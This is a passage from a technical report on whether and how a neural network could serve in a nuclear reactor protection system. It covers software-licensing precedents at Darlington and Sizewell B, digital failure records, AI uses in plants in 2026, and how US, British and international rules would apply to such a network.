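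A simplified pressure trip shows how this works. To stop the output flickering when the pressure hovers near the set point, the requirement keeps the previous output within a narrow band:

| Measured pressure (pounds per square inch) | Required output |
|---|---|
| 2,400 or more | Trip |
| From 2,380 up to, but not including, 2,400 | Same as before |
| Below 2,380 | No trip |

Inspectors can first check that the table's rows cover every possible pressure and that no pressure falls in two rows. The inspectors then derive the corresponding table from the code. If a programmer has written "greater than 2,400" instead of "2,400 or more", the code's table puts a reading of exactly 2,400 in the middle row. The two tables differ, so the inspectors find the fault without running the program. A test series would find it only if it included that reading.

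Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, describe the purpose as systematically comparing program behaviour with engineering specifications. The regulator approved the first licence in 1990. Its confidence in the software rested mainly on this agreement between code and requirement rather than on a measured failure probability. Canadian practice did set a target for each shutdown system as a whole to be unavailable no more than one-thousandth of the time.

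The regulator approved the systems but gave Ontario Hydro a number of years to redesign them so that they would be easier to maintain, as *Software certification experience in the canadian nuclear industry* reports. Software that inspectors have laboriously shown to be correct may still be hard to change safely, and they must repeat the comparison after each change. The redesigned software went through a new certification, for which engineers had written the requirements tables from the beginning.

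### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, started up in 1995 with a primary protection system based on microprocessors. The software had roughly 100,000 lines of code, several times as many as Darlington's. British inspectors doubted that anyone could show that such a large program was as reliable as the designers wanted.

They asked for two kinds of evidence. The developers had to show that they had worked to a high standard at every stage, and independent assessors had to examine the finished product. This examination included mathematical analysis of the source code, a comparison of that code with the compiled machine instructions, and a large programme of tests on simulated plant transients. The designers had originally aimed for a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. Published accounts generally give the figure accepted for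 the safety case as 1 in 1,000.

The plant could live with the weaker figure because it also had a secondary protection system, which used magnetic-core logic and no software. The secondary system covers the more frequent kinds of fault. The following frequencies are invented to show why this division makes sense:

| Fault | How often it occurs | What protects the plant | How often protection fails |
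|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Once in 10 years | Primary alone | Once in 10,000 years |
| Frequent | Once in 10 years | Primary and secondary | Once in 10 million years |
| Rare | Once in 10,000 years | Primary alone | Once in 10 million years |

In the second row, the secondary system is assumed to miss one in 1,000 of the demands that the primary misses. That assumption is easier to defend when one system has no software. The table also shows that the computer was trusted to act alone only on faults that the plant would probably never experience.

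For a neural network, this is the most useful of the three precedents. The backup was valuable however reliable people judged the software to be, and the inspectors did not have to accept a very low failure probability for it. But the software's claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 still needed evidence, much of which came from analysing the code line by line.

### Failure records of digital equipment

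Failure records should show how systems performed in service, whereas the three cases concern what people could demonstrate beforehand. In the 2026 NRC study, Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho National Laboratory first looked at the 1,580 reports that US plant owners were required to file on safety-significant events between 2016 and 2023. They picked out 206 with a keyword search and, after checking these manually, confirmed 43 as digital failures, 23 in hardware and 20 in software.

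Reports of digital events rose from five in 2016 to eight in 2023, while the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The digital share therefore rose from 1.37 per cent to 5.56 per cent, mainly because the total fell. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips. Turbine control and feedwater control accounted for about 40 per cent of the digital events, and reactor protection for 7.1 per cent.

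The researchers also searched a broader industry database covering 1997 to 2023. They identified 636 of 2,104 candidate events as potentially digital. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with 31 involving both. Plant staff had recorded no cause for 88.5 per cent of the hardware failures and 61.2 per cent of the software failures. Because most causes are unknown, nobody can tell how many of these failures would have recurred in an identical channel.

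Neither search produced a count of common-cause failures. For these failures, the NRC study relies on two earlier reviews, one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, and one by Brookhaven National Laboratory.

| Review | Period | Digital events analysed | Common-cause findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 1987–2006 | 322 | Defects common to redundant equipment in 104 events |
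| Brookhaven | 2005–2016 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures |
| NRC, owners' reports | 2016–2023 | 43 | No separate count |
| NRC, industry database | 1997–2023 | 636 | No separate count |

Of EPRI's 322 events, 49 affected safety-related systems, and 27 of those involved a common defect. None was an actual common-cause failure of a whole safety system. The one potential case linked to software was a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked the signal for emergency injection under certain conditions, though operators could still have started the injection by hand. The case is a warning for anyone who attaches an elaborate monitor to a neural network, because a feature added to find faults can also interfere with protection.

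Common defects were more frequent among the safety-related events (55 per cent) than among the others (28 per cent), probably because safety systems use identical channels. Common defects seldom became common failures, because either the triggering conditions did not arise or someone found the defect first.

Forty-nine events is also a small sample. If about 6 per cent of such events were system-level common-cause failures, and the events were independent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 49. The record therefore cannot rule out the one-in-twenty share used earlier to show how voting loses its benefit. EPRI has proposed 0.05 as a general value for digital equipment, provided that designers follow its engineering method.

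Other analysts use very different values. For identical software modules in redundant channels, Nordic studies often assume a share of 1.0, meaning that whenever one module fails, they all do. Four copies of one fixed network would count as identical modules. An older NRC study of a digital system that starts emergency injection tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 because no measured value was available. The system's estimated unavailability rose about 25-fold from the lowest assumption to the highest.

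*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system for engineering and operations, cites the Liu and Ma study for the finding that software faults common to every copy are the dominant common-cause concern. The study does make this point, but it draws it from IAEA guidance rather than from the failures it counted, so the concern rests on sound logic and not on statistics from operating plants.

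The records contain more direct evidence of one failure mode that matters for the boiling-margin network, in which the equipment produces a plausible but wrong value. The older NRC study sorted 62 digital failures from 1990 to 1993 by effect. In 26 of them, the equipment had evaluated a plant parameter incorrectly or incompletely, and software was the cause in 15.

None of these counts can be used to calculate a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) explain in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the databases do not consistently record how many devices exist, how long they have run or how many demands they have faced. Ten failures could come from a thousand demands or a million. They also warn that a high number of failures does not necessarily mean a high risk. Radiation monitors and plant process computers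 produced more than half of the 636 events, but many of their functions only inform the operators.

### AI in operating plants in late 2026

There is much less operating experience with AI than with digital protection. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Later publications do not change that finding.

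Existing uses of AI in the nuclear industry are mostly advisory. At Diablo Canyon in California, the owner introduced a generative AI tool to help staff search the plant's documents. In 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced tools for use before a plant is built, to draft licensing documents and speed up design. A mistake by such a tool can still harm safety if an engineer relies on it, but a person has time to check the source.

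In maintenance, neural networks have an established use in monitoring equipment for early signs of wear. Their output is used to recommend actions such as checking a pump or replacing a bearing. In inspection, software marks suspicious places in images or other measurements for an inspector to examine. The two applications that ONR studied with industry both interpreted visual data, and both were still proposals. The main danger in inspection is missing a defect, which may then go unnoticed until the next inspection.

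The public record contains no operating experience with neural networks that initiate automatic safety actions. The NRC study mentions in its general description of digital equipment that logic units often use methods such as neural networks, but it names no plant that uses one to trip the reactor and includes none in its lists of failed components. In November 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues reported results for reactor anomaly detection but described several of the mechanisms needed for reactor control as research targets. Their design leaves the final decision to validated physics.

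A public record can miss software embedded in plant equipment. A European review of events from 2013 to 2018, summarised by the NRC, describes a plant that discovered years after installation that relays in its emergency diesel generator controls contained software. A supplier could similarly build a small trained model into a sensor or valve controller, and the buyer might not think to ask about it.

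The most ambitious announcement of the year came from China. In July 2026 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented plans for AI in ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, calls ADANES an AI system, but the name belongs to the nuclear plant concept. The AI is an architecture within it. China Daily, which Zaremba quotes, lists five layers:

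- a common store of data
- models of how the plant behaves physically
- control of the physical system
- coordination of AI agents
- continuous evolution

The plan covers design, commissioning, operation and maintenance. Developers are also working on a platform to verify the engineering. Zaremba reports no plant operating under this architecture, so the announcement shows intent but provides little evidence of what works.

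Two features affect fail-safe design. The first is the accelerator-driven reactor, in which a particle beam strikes a target and releases neutrons that the core needs because it cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Cutting the beam therefore stops the chain reaction, much as cutting the current releases control rods, although decay heat remains. A designer could allow a neural network only to cut the beam, which would be a form of trip-only authority. The second feature is "continuous evolution". If it means that models with control authority keep learning in service, no assurance method that assumes a fixed network would still apply.

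### Where the precedent stops

There is some truth in the argument that regulators once distrusted software, came to accept it, and will come to accept neural networks by the same route. Asmis writes that, in approving software since Darlington, regulators have placed heavy emphasis on testing, systematic inspection, standard processes and qualified people. Testing carries over to a fixed network with little change, as do control of modifications, a modest reliability claim and a backup of a different kind.

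At Darlington, engineers derived a complete table of behaviour from the code, so they could find actions that no requirement mentioned. Engineers cannot inspect the boiling-margin network in the same way, because its weights yield no such table. A verifier can prove the properties that engineers write down, which covers the first half of Parnas's comparison, but it does not reveal behaviour that they did not think to check.

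How much the old demands achieved is also disputed. Wahlström believes that the effort to prove digital safety systems acceptable has grown to unreasonable levels, and notes that the 2014 Finnish rules contained more than 8,000 requirements. He also sees no technical justification, on grounds of cost and benefit, for requiring analogue equipment in certain critical loops. EPRI's review found no actual safety-system failures, which might support him but might equally be the result of the demands he criticises. NRC acknowledges that scarce failure data may reflect good design practice. Nobody ran a comparison group of plants with lightly checked protection software, so the operating record cannot show which explanation is right.

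A neural network would make this dispute harder to settle, because its owner could not simply correct a fault at its source. The owner would have to raise the set point to allow for the error, restrict the conditions in which the channel may be used, or switch to the conventional trip while the network is retrained. A plant that relied on the network's accuracy to run at its normal power level would have to reduce power in the meantime.

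## Legal and standards analysis: what existing nuclear rules require

Regulators reviewed the first protection computers under criteria written for analogue circuits, and a neural network today would similarly be reviewed under rules not written for it. US rules do not explicitly address AI, according to *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and General Electric. But because a network runs on digital equipment, it must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control, which vary in strictness with the network's function and safety class. British law mostly sets goals, which apply to equipment of any kind.

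### The texts in force in December 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025 and which called for final rules by late November 2026. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors that makes more use of risk analysis. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

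In October, NRC issued a final rule much narrower than the July overhaul. It helps commercial applicants use earlier authorisations of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, so the July overhaul was still a proposal in late October. The General Design Criteria in Part 50 keep their long-standing wording unless a final version of the overhaul changes them, and an applicant in December 2026 would have to check whether one has been issued.

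In Britain, ONR is revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases. It published a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 18 September. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version. Until the final version is published, the 2014 edition with its January 2020 revisions remains current.

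These texts do not all bind a plant owner in the same way.

| Text | Status | What it means for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| General Design Criteria 20–24 (US) | Regulation | Comply or obtain an exemption |
| IEEE 603, 1991 edition | Industry standard that a US regulation makes compulsory | Comply or persuade NRC to accept an alternative |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2, 2016 edition | Industry standard that an NRC guide accepts, with exceptions | Use it or justify another method |
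| NRC policy on digital common-cause failure | Policy that NRC staff apply in reviews | Address it in the licence application |
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and site licence conditions (UK) | Law | Comply |
| Safety Assessment Principles and their guides (UK) | Guidance for inspectors | Follow them or show an equivalent outcome |
| IAEA design requirements | International standard | Comply where national rules adopt them |
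| IEC 61513 and IEC 60880 | Voluntary standards | Follow them as evidence of good practice |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report without requirements | Use it for methods and vocabulary |

### The boiling-margin network under the US criteria

The General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors. Of the several that cover protection systems, criteria 20 to 24 are the most relevant to the boiling-margin network.

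| Criterion | Main requirement | Design that could comply | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, functions | Trip automatically before a foreseeable disturbance takes the fuel past its limits | Trip-only authority or a conventional backup | How many cases between the analysed disturbances need checking |
| 21, reliability and testing | Survive any single failure, and allow tests during operation | Four separate channels | What failure probability counts as "high functional reliability" |
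| 22, independence | Use diversity as far as practical | A conventional backup | How different two trained networks must be |
| 23, failure modes | Fail into a safe state on loss of power, disconnection or a harsh environment | De-energise-to-trip outputs with a watchdog and input range checks | Whether a plausible wrong number counts as a failure |
| 24, separation | Keep protection intact when a control component fails | Separate networks for the trip and the spray valve | Whether shared training data counts as a connection |

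Criterion 20 may be easier for a neural network to meet than it first appears, because applicants usually demonstrate compliance by analysing a finite list of disturbances, such as a pump failure or an unplanned rod withdrawal, and a network might pass tests on every one. With a conventional calculation, reviewers can reasonably assume that a slightly different pump failure will give a slightly different result. That assumption may not hold for a network, and the criterion does not specify what reviewers should require when it doesn't.

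The periodic tests under criterion 21 would also show less about a neural network than they do about a transmitter. Technicians could feed stored measurements into a channel and confirm that it returns the expected ratio. This would reveal a damaged processor or an altered weight, but a network with an error present since training would pass every time.

IEEE 603 also requires that a protective action, once started, run to completion even if the signal that started it disappears. For example, if the network's ratio falls to 1.28 for long enough to trip the channels and then returns to 1.50, the reactor must still shut down. Designers can meet this requirement with a conventional latch after the comparator.

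The standard also calls for direct measurements as far as feasible and practical. No instrument measures the boiling ratio, so an inferred value is acceptable in principle, as it was for the core protection calculators.

Sharing a transmitter between control and protection is more difficult because one fault can create a need for protection and disable one of the channels that should provide it. Suppose the network that controls the spray valve shares a pressure transmitter with one margin channel, and the transmitter starts to read high. The control network opens the valve to lower a pressure that is already normal. This shrinks the real margin, while the false reading makes the channel overestimate it. IEEE 603 requires the remaining equipment to provide protection even after one further failure. Four channels with a two-out-of-four vote meet this requirement because two good channels would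 remain, but three channels with a two-out-of-three vote do not, because only one would.

For set points, the standard requires a documented method of allowing for uncertainty. Under NRC's review guidance for the boiling margin, there should be a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the steam film does not form on the hottest fuel rod. This test works well when errors cluster around zero and large ones are rare, but the guidance limits only how often the prediction may fail, not the size of the error. A network that is accurate to 3 per cent on 96 per cent of conditions could therefore pass a test based only on the share of acceptable results, even if it predicts double the true ratio on the other 4 per cent.

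### Software and common-cause failure in the United States

IEEE 7-4.3.2, which applies IEEE 603 to computers, requires developers to either validate software tools, such as compilers, or check their output thoroughly enough to find the defects they could introduce. The program that trains a neural network is such a tool, and its output is the network's weights. Nobody can show that training always produces correct weights, so developers would have to check the finished network by proof and testing.

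The standard also requires independent verification and validation. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn that overlap between datasets can make the results look better than they are. Using a separate team to test the network is therefore not enough to make the testing independent if that team uses the developers' data.

The NRC's policy on digital common-cause failure addresses the possibility that a shared software fault might disable every channel. The applicant analyzes the accidents in the safety analysis with that fault present, using realistic assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. If the results are unacceptable, the applicant can provide a diverse means of protection, which may be non-safety equipment of sufficient quality. In 2023 the Commission that heads the NRC also allowed applicants to justify other solutions by risk analysis. The control room still needs independent displays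 and manual controls for critical safety functions.

For the boiling-margin network, the shared fault is that all four copies wrongly report a margin of 1.6. Trip-only authority and a conventional backup both pass if the conventional trips keep the fuel within acceptable limits. A runtime monitor passes only if the same fault can't also disable the monitor. Separately trained networks would need an argument that they are diverse enough, and the policy doesn't define how much diversity is enough. The risk-analysis route needs a failure probability for the network, and assessors disagree about whether they can obtain one.

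NRC's review guidance also allows an applicant to stop considering a common-cause failure if the device is simple enough to test completely. The tests must cover every combination of inputs and every internal state, and confirm the right output each time. Most protection software has far too many internal states for this, but the option suits a small, fixed network without memory well, because no internal state carries over from one calculation to the next.

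Suppose each of the four measurements reaches the network as a 12-bit number, which has 4,096 possible values. The number of combinations is

4,096⁴ = 2⁴⁸ ≈ 280 trillion

At a billion calculations a second, the test would take a little over three days. With ten inputs there would be about 10³⁶ combinations, too many for any computer to test.

Testing every input would settle Adelard's point about failures between tested points, but a subchannel code could never calculate all 280 trillion correct answers. Engineers would have to run the code on a coarser grid and set limits between the grid points, as they would for a formal proof. Complete testing could cover the trained function, but engineers would still have to address the rest of the channel's software, which handles signals and communications and, unlike the network, has internal states.

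### The British duty and the two-part justification

The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors usually describe this as reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which requires the same tests. The courts have interpreted the duty as requiring employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR also attaches 36 standard conditions to site licences (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 2026), including one that requires an adequate safety case.

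An invented example shows how the duty applies to a network without a backup. Suppose the plant needs a boiling-margin trip once in ten years and the network misses one demand in 1,000, so the reactor misses a needed trip once in 10,000 years. A conventional backup would catch 99 in 100 of those misses, reducing the chance of a missed trip over 40 years by about 0.4 percentage points. If each missed trip would cause £10 billion of harm, the backup is worth about £40 million. The owner could refuse to install it only if it cost far more than that, and a few extra comparators and relays would not cost far more than £40 million.

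ONR's Principles help inspectors judge whether an owner has met the duty. Under the 2014 edition, the justification for a computer-based safety system should have two parts. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) explains how inspectors should assess each part.

The first part, production excellence, requires developers to show that they followed accepted standards, used a sound quality management system and tested every function. Quality management is no harder for a network than for ordinary software. But accepted standards for protection software describe how to turn a specification into code, whereas a network's detailed behaviour comes from training data. Where no suitable standard exists, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) allows developers to adapt a standard for similar equipment or, failing that, rely on experience, tests and analysis.

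The other part is independent confidence building, in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably by different methods. For the boiling-margin network, the team might use a second verifier, its own accident test cases and a subchannel code not used in training. In its guide, ONR expects an especially comprehensive demonstration of any new and unproven technique, so the team would have to justify the verifier before relying on the proof.

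If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the owner must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat an adequate portion of the independent checks. This is a heavy burden for a neural network because the usual correction is retraining, which can change the network's output for any input.

The guide also limits how much reliability an owner can claim:

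| Claim | Limit on the pfd |
|---|---|
| A computer-based system without a robust justification | 0.3 |
| Several low-integrity safety-related systems combined in one accident sequence | 0.1 |
| The best claim for a single computer-based safety system at present | 0.0001 |

Even a modest role for the network needs a full justification. An owner who wants credit for the network catching nine in ten of the demands that a backup misses is claiming a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.1. That is below 0.3, so the two-part procedure applies.

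Inspectors also have to ask why the plant needs a computer, since complexity makes safety harder to demonstrate. The owner of a four-input network would have to explain what it offers over a lookup table. If diverse systems perform a safety function of the highest category and one of them uses a computer, the guide expects another to work without one. A hardwired trip on low flow or high power could therefore be a sufficient backup for the network, but a second digital channel would not. Sizewell B's secondary system likewise had no software.

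### What the 2026 revision changes

The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) is shorter and more general. ONR (2026) says the draft replaces "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" so that the principle also covers logic chips that engineers configure for a task. The draft does not add a principle for trained functions. Its section on safety cases mentions AI, but only as a tool for writing them.

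The draft keeps the substance of the two-part justification, which combines a good production approach with independent assessment, the amount of which depends on the reliability claimed. However, the principle on programmable systems no longer recommends statistical testing, and the one on common-cause failure no longer gives a numerical limit. The 2014 edition advised against claiming fewer than one common-cause failure per 100,000 demands, even for a simple system. The 2023 guide still contains the reliability limits for computers, but its next major review is due in December 2026.

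Some of the draft's other principles suit the boiling-margin network better than its software principles do. Under one of them, if a safety system cannot use a directly related variable to detect a fault, the variable it uses should have a known relationship with the one that matters. Engineers know every weight in the network, but an inspector may doubt that this means they know the relationship. A proof that the estimated ratio always falls as power rises would be much better evidence.

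The draft also prefers that the principal safety system detect a fault through different variables. A backup that trips on pump speed would therefore be a stronger choice than one that calculates the margin from the same flow reading. Power reactors should generally need no human action for about 30 minutes after a fault, which rules out an operator as the fallback for the boiling margin. A network that manages decay heat over many hours could still have an operator as its fallback.

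### International requirements and standards

The IAEA's requirements for reactor design, *SSR-2/1*, call for appropriate standards throughout the life of computer-based equipment and an assessment by experts who are independent of its designers and suppliers. If an essential safety function needs high reliability and nobody can demonstrate that reliability with high confidence, the plant must have a diverse means of performing the function. ONR's guide reproduces a similar requirement from the Western European regulators' association. The requirement for a diverse means is the clearest instruction in any of these texts on what to do with a network that assessors cannot fully assess.

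IEC 61513 covers the whole instrumentation and control system, from the plant's safety requirements through design and operation to modification. It would apply to the network's architecture without much difficulty, because it deals with how functions, channels and backups fit together. IEC 60880, which covers software for the most important functions, would be harder to apply. It calls for developers to verify each stage of the work against the one before. A reviewer can trace a requirement such as "trip below 1.30" into the comparator's code, but not into the network's weights.

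ISO/IEC TR 5469, which Adelard includes in its survey of recent AI standards, deals directly with AI in safety functions. It classifies each use of AI by its role, separating AI that can make automatic decisions within a safety function from AI that supports development or has no effect on safety. It also sorts the technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards are sufficient, developers can fill the gaps with additional methods, or no known set of methods is enough.

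The boiling-margin network probably belongs in the second class, since proof, testing and monitoring can cover at least part of what the usual standards cannot. That would make it a candidate for a safety function but would not establish how much evidence is enough. The report contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is intended to include some. A nuclear regulator would still have to decide whether to accept it.

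### Unlisted failure modes and the fail-safe rule

A network can satisfy the wording of criterion 23 even though nobody can list the inputs that make it fail. The criterion names disconnection, loss of energy and harsh environments. Designers can address each of these by cutting the current to the relays and showing that the channel trips. A broken input wire also requires a range check.

Because criterion 23 introduces its list of conditions with "such as", a strict reviewer could argue that it also covers unusual plant conditions, so that a false value of 1.6 during an accident would violate it. On a narrower reading, criterion 23 covers lost services and damaged equipment, while criteria 20 to 22 and the common-cause policy cover wrong results. The narrower reading seems to fit the listed examples better, and it matches how engineers treat a faulty formula in conventional software. Under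 this reading, the network's main danger has to be addressed through the other criteria.

The British 2014 Principles go further and state that designers should identify potential failure modes, using formal analysis where appropriate, and ideally leave no unsafe ones. The short list of effects at the network's output could meet the first expectation. But a ratio that is too high is an unsafe failure mode, so the network by itself does not fail safe. The draft edition states more directly that where a system cannot fail safe, the safety analysis should examine its unsafe failure modes.

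The IAEA requirement that a component's failure should not prevent the safety function applies to the whole arrangement, so a design can comply even if its neural network fails. Under trip-only authority, a false value of 1.6 leaves the conventional trips working and the design complies, but if the plant relies on the network alone, the same value prevents the trip. Designers can therefore comply without a complete list of the causes of failure, provided that they list every effect and show that something else handles the dangerous ones.

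### Whether a backup lowers the network's safety class

US regulations classify equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it during the accidents in its design basis, for example to shut the reactor down. Under trip-only authority, the plant relies on the conventional trips, so the network could be classified as non-safety equipment. Al Rashdan and colleagues explain that such equipment mainly has to avoid interfering with safety-related systems, though plants may apply additional quality measures if a risk assessment shows that the equipment is important.

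The relay contact that the network opens is in series with the safety circuit, and a short circuit in the network's computer could reach that circuit through a poor connection. The contact and the isolation device would therefore have to be safety-related, even if the computer behind them is not. Under British guidance, equipment that stops a failure from spreading between two systems likewise takes the higher of their safety classes.

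British practice first assigns a function to Category A, B or C according to its importance, then classifies each piece of equipment by its role in performing that function. Under ONR's draft, the categorisation should generally ignore redundancy and diversity, so having a backup does not lower the category of the boiling-margin trip. The principal means of performing a Category A function is Class 1, and equipment that contributes significantly to that function is Class 2. A neural network beside a conventional Class 1 trip could be Class 2, or Class 3 if its contribution is small.

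The network's class depends on its role in the safety case, not necessarily on the order in which the trips act. Suppose the network normally trips first, at 1.30, but analysis shows that the conventional system protects the fuel by itself. The conventional system can then be the principal means of protection. If the owner lowers the set point to 1.20 to gain power and relies on the network's greater accuracy, the network becomes the principal means and needs Class 1 evidence, even though the wiring is the same.

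US rules also let plant owners reduce some special requirements for safety-related equipment with low safety significance. A neural network that qualified would still be classified as safety-related. However, the owner has to support the claim of low significance with a risk assessment, which needs some estimate of how often the network fails.

### What counts as deterministic

Nuclear engineers want protection software to be deterministic, but they use the word in several ways. The IAEA's guide on instrumentation and control distinguishes deterministic behaviour, where the same sequence of valid inputs always produces the same outputs, from deterministic timing, where the delay between input and output has a guaranteed minimum and maximum.

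A fixed boiling-margin network can have both predictable timing and repeatable results. It performs the same multiplications and additions for every set of measurements, so its calculation time barely varies. Its timing may therefore be easier to assess than that of a conventional program that takes a longer path for some inputs than for others. However, some processors add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. If the result is very close to 1.30, the channel might trip on one run and not on another with the same measurements.

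| Type of network | Same inputs give the same output? |
|---|---|
| Fixed, without memory | Yes, on suitable hardware |
| Fixed, with memory of earlier readings | Yes, if it also starts from the same state |
| Randomly switches off units to estimate its own uncertainty | Only if the designers fix the random sequence |
| Keeps learning in service | No, because the weights change |

Repeatability doesn't make the output predictable to an engineer. A deterministic network that returns 1.6 instead of 1.2 for a given input will do so every time. Reviewers who ask for "predictable and repeatable" behaviour may want to foresee the output from the design, but the texts contain no test for that. Proofs over a whole input region come closest to this kind of predictability, because engineers can use them to determine in advance what range of outputs to expect.

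ONR's guide uses "deterministic" in another sense. It says that the case for software should rest primarily on deterministic methods, meaning analysis of the design against fixed requirements rather than estimates of probability, with statistical testing as support. A strong statistical record would not make up for a lack of such analysis, so the network's developers would probably have to offer formal proof instead.

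### When retraining needs fresh approval

US plant owners can make many changes without asking the NRC first, but they must check each change against a set of questions in the regulations. For example, they must determine whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, or create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result. If the answer to any question is yes, or if the change affects the plant's technical specifications, the owner needs a licence amendment.

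The rules have no separate category for retraining, so whether it needs a license amendment depends on the design. In the channel with a clipped correction, a conventional calculation trips the reactor at 1.25 whatever the network does. If the owner retrains the network but leaves the limiter alone, the safety analysis is unchanged. The owner then has a good case for proceeding without an amendment, after checking that the new version does not cause more spurious trips.

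If the plant relies on the network's accuracy, the owner has to compare two failure probabilities that may both be poorly known. To support a claim that the likelihood of malfunction has not increased by more than a minimal amount, the owner would need a proof or a new series of tests, because a lower average error is not enough. The owner will probably need a license amendment.

In Britain, Licence Condition 22 requires the licensee to control modifications and grade them by their importance to safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require its consent before the licensee moves from one stage of a modification to the next. The independent checks apply to the finished product, so they are needed again when a network's weights change. A small change to a comparator may justify repeating only some of them, but after a network is retrained there is little basis for choosing which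 to skip.

Learning in service would be almost impossible to reconcile with the British text. ONR's draft says that there should be no means of altering a safety system's logic or data except through secure maintenance provisions under strict administrative control. This principle covers a network's weights whether they count as logic or as data. An owner could still record plant data, retrain a copy elsewhere and install it during a shutdown as a controlled modification.

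### Prescriptive and goal-setting regulation

American rules tend to prescribe what a plant must have, while British rules tend to set a goal and leave the owner to show how the plant meets it, but each system uses both approaches. The American Criterion 23 sets a goal and accepts a state that is safe on "some other defined basis". The guide from ONR, the British regulator, contains precise reliability limits and expects a non-computer system in some cases. The two systems differ most in legal force. US regulations make IEEE 603 compulsory. By contrast, Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that ONR's policy describes relevant good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

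Prescriptive rules give an applicant a fair idea of what to build and give outsiders a fixed text to check it against. They also make some requirements harder to argue away. An owner cannot easily justify giving up the separation between protection and control by claiming that a network is very accurate. This protection matters when a technology's average performance is persuasive but its worst-case behavior is hard to assess. The disadvantage is that a rule may not cover the danger it was meant to control. For example, a network can pass every condition named in criterion 23 and still return a false value of 1.6.

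Under goal-setting regulation, by contrast, the owner must show that the risk is low enough, whatever the text lists, so the safety case must cover a false 1.6. The owner may also use evidence that ONR did not anticipate when it wrote its guidance, such as a proof over the whole input region. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR found that the Principles were strong but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and further reasoning to apply to AI.

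Because of that flexibility, an owner cannot know in advance which argument an inspector will accept, and for neural networks there is little established practice to compare it with. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) criticises the British system more generally for risk aversion and for putting process ahead of outcome. An inspector who is blamed for a bad approval but gets no credit for a good one has a strong reason to ask for another study.

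Neither goal-setting nor prescriptive regulation has a clear advantage for a network that carries no safety credit, since the conventional equipment satisfies both. For a network that the plant relies on, goal-setting seems better at exposing dangerous failures, while prescription seems better at ensuring an independent backup. The British expectation of a non-computer system combines the two approaches, because the owner may argue for the network on its merits but also has to build the non-computer system.

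## Regulators' reviews and trial safety cases

Nuclear rules do not prohibit a neural network in a protection system, but they do not specify how much evidence one would need. Because no such network is in service, regulators have searched their own rules for passages that would cause problems if applied to AI, and have worked through mock safety cases with industry for less demanding uses.

### The NRC's gap assessment

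In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. The assessment, published in October 2024, covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient", but says clarification or guidance may help in some areas.

The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, did the analysis. It started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within a guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether the guide gave reviewers enough help in evaluating it. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and then looked for conflicts in the regulations. The last column of the table below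 applies the institute's eight categories to the boiling-margin network.

| Category | Potential gap | Bearing on the boiling-margin network |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guides assume that a person acts | Small, since the trip is already automatic |
| Special computations | Too little advice on judging calculations made with AI | Direct |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Lists of systems to test may omit AI | Direct |
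| Habitability | The guides assume that people occupy the control room | None |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guides assume that technicians do the work | Direct |
| Software for safety-related uses | The guides are adequate but may need additions | Direct |
| Radiation safety support | The guides assume that certified professionals do the work | None |
| Training and human factors | Operators' roles may change | Matters if an operator is the fallback |

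Implied manual actions were also the main source of possible conflict in the regulations. Most requirements, however, specify that an action must be completed but not that a person must do it. Implied manual actions would matter more for a network that manages cooling after a trip, because operators now do much of that work.

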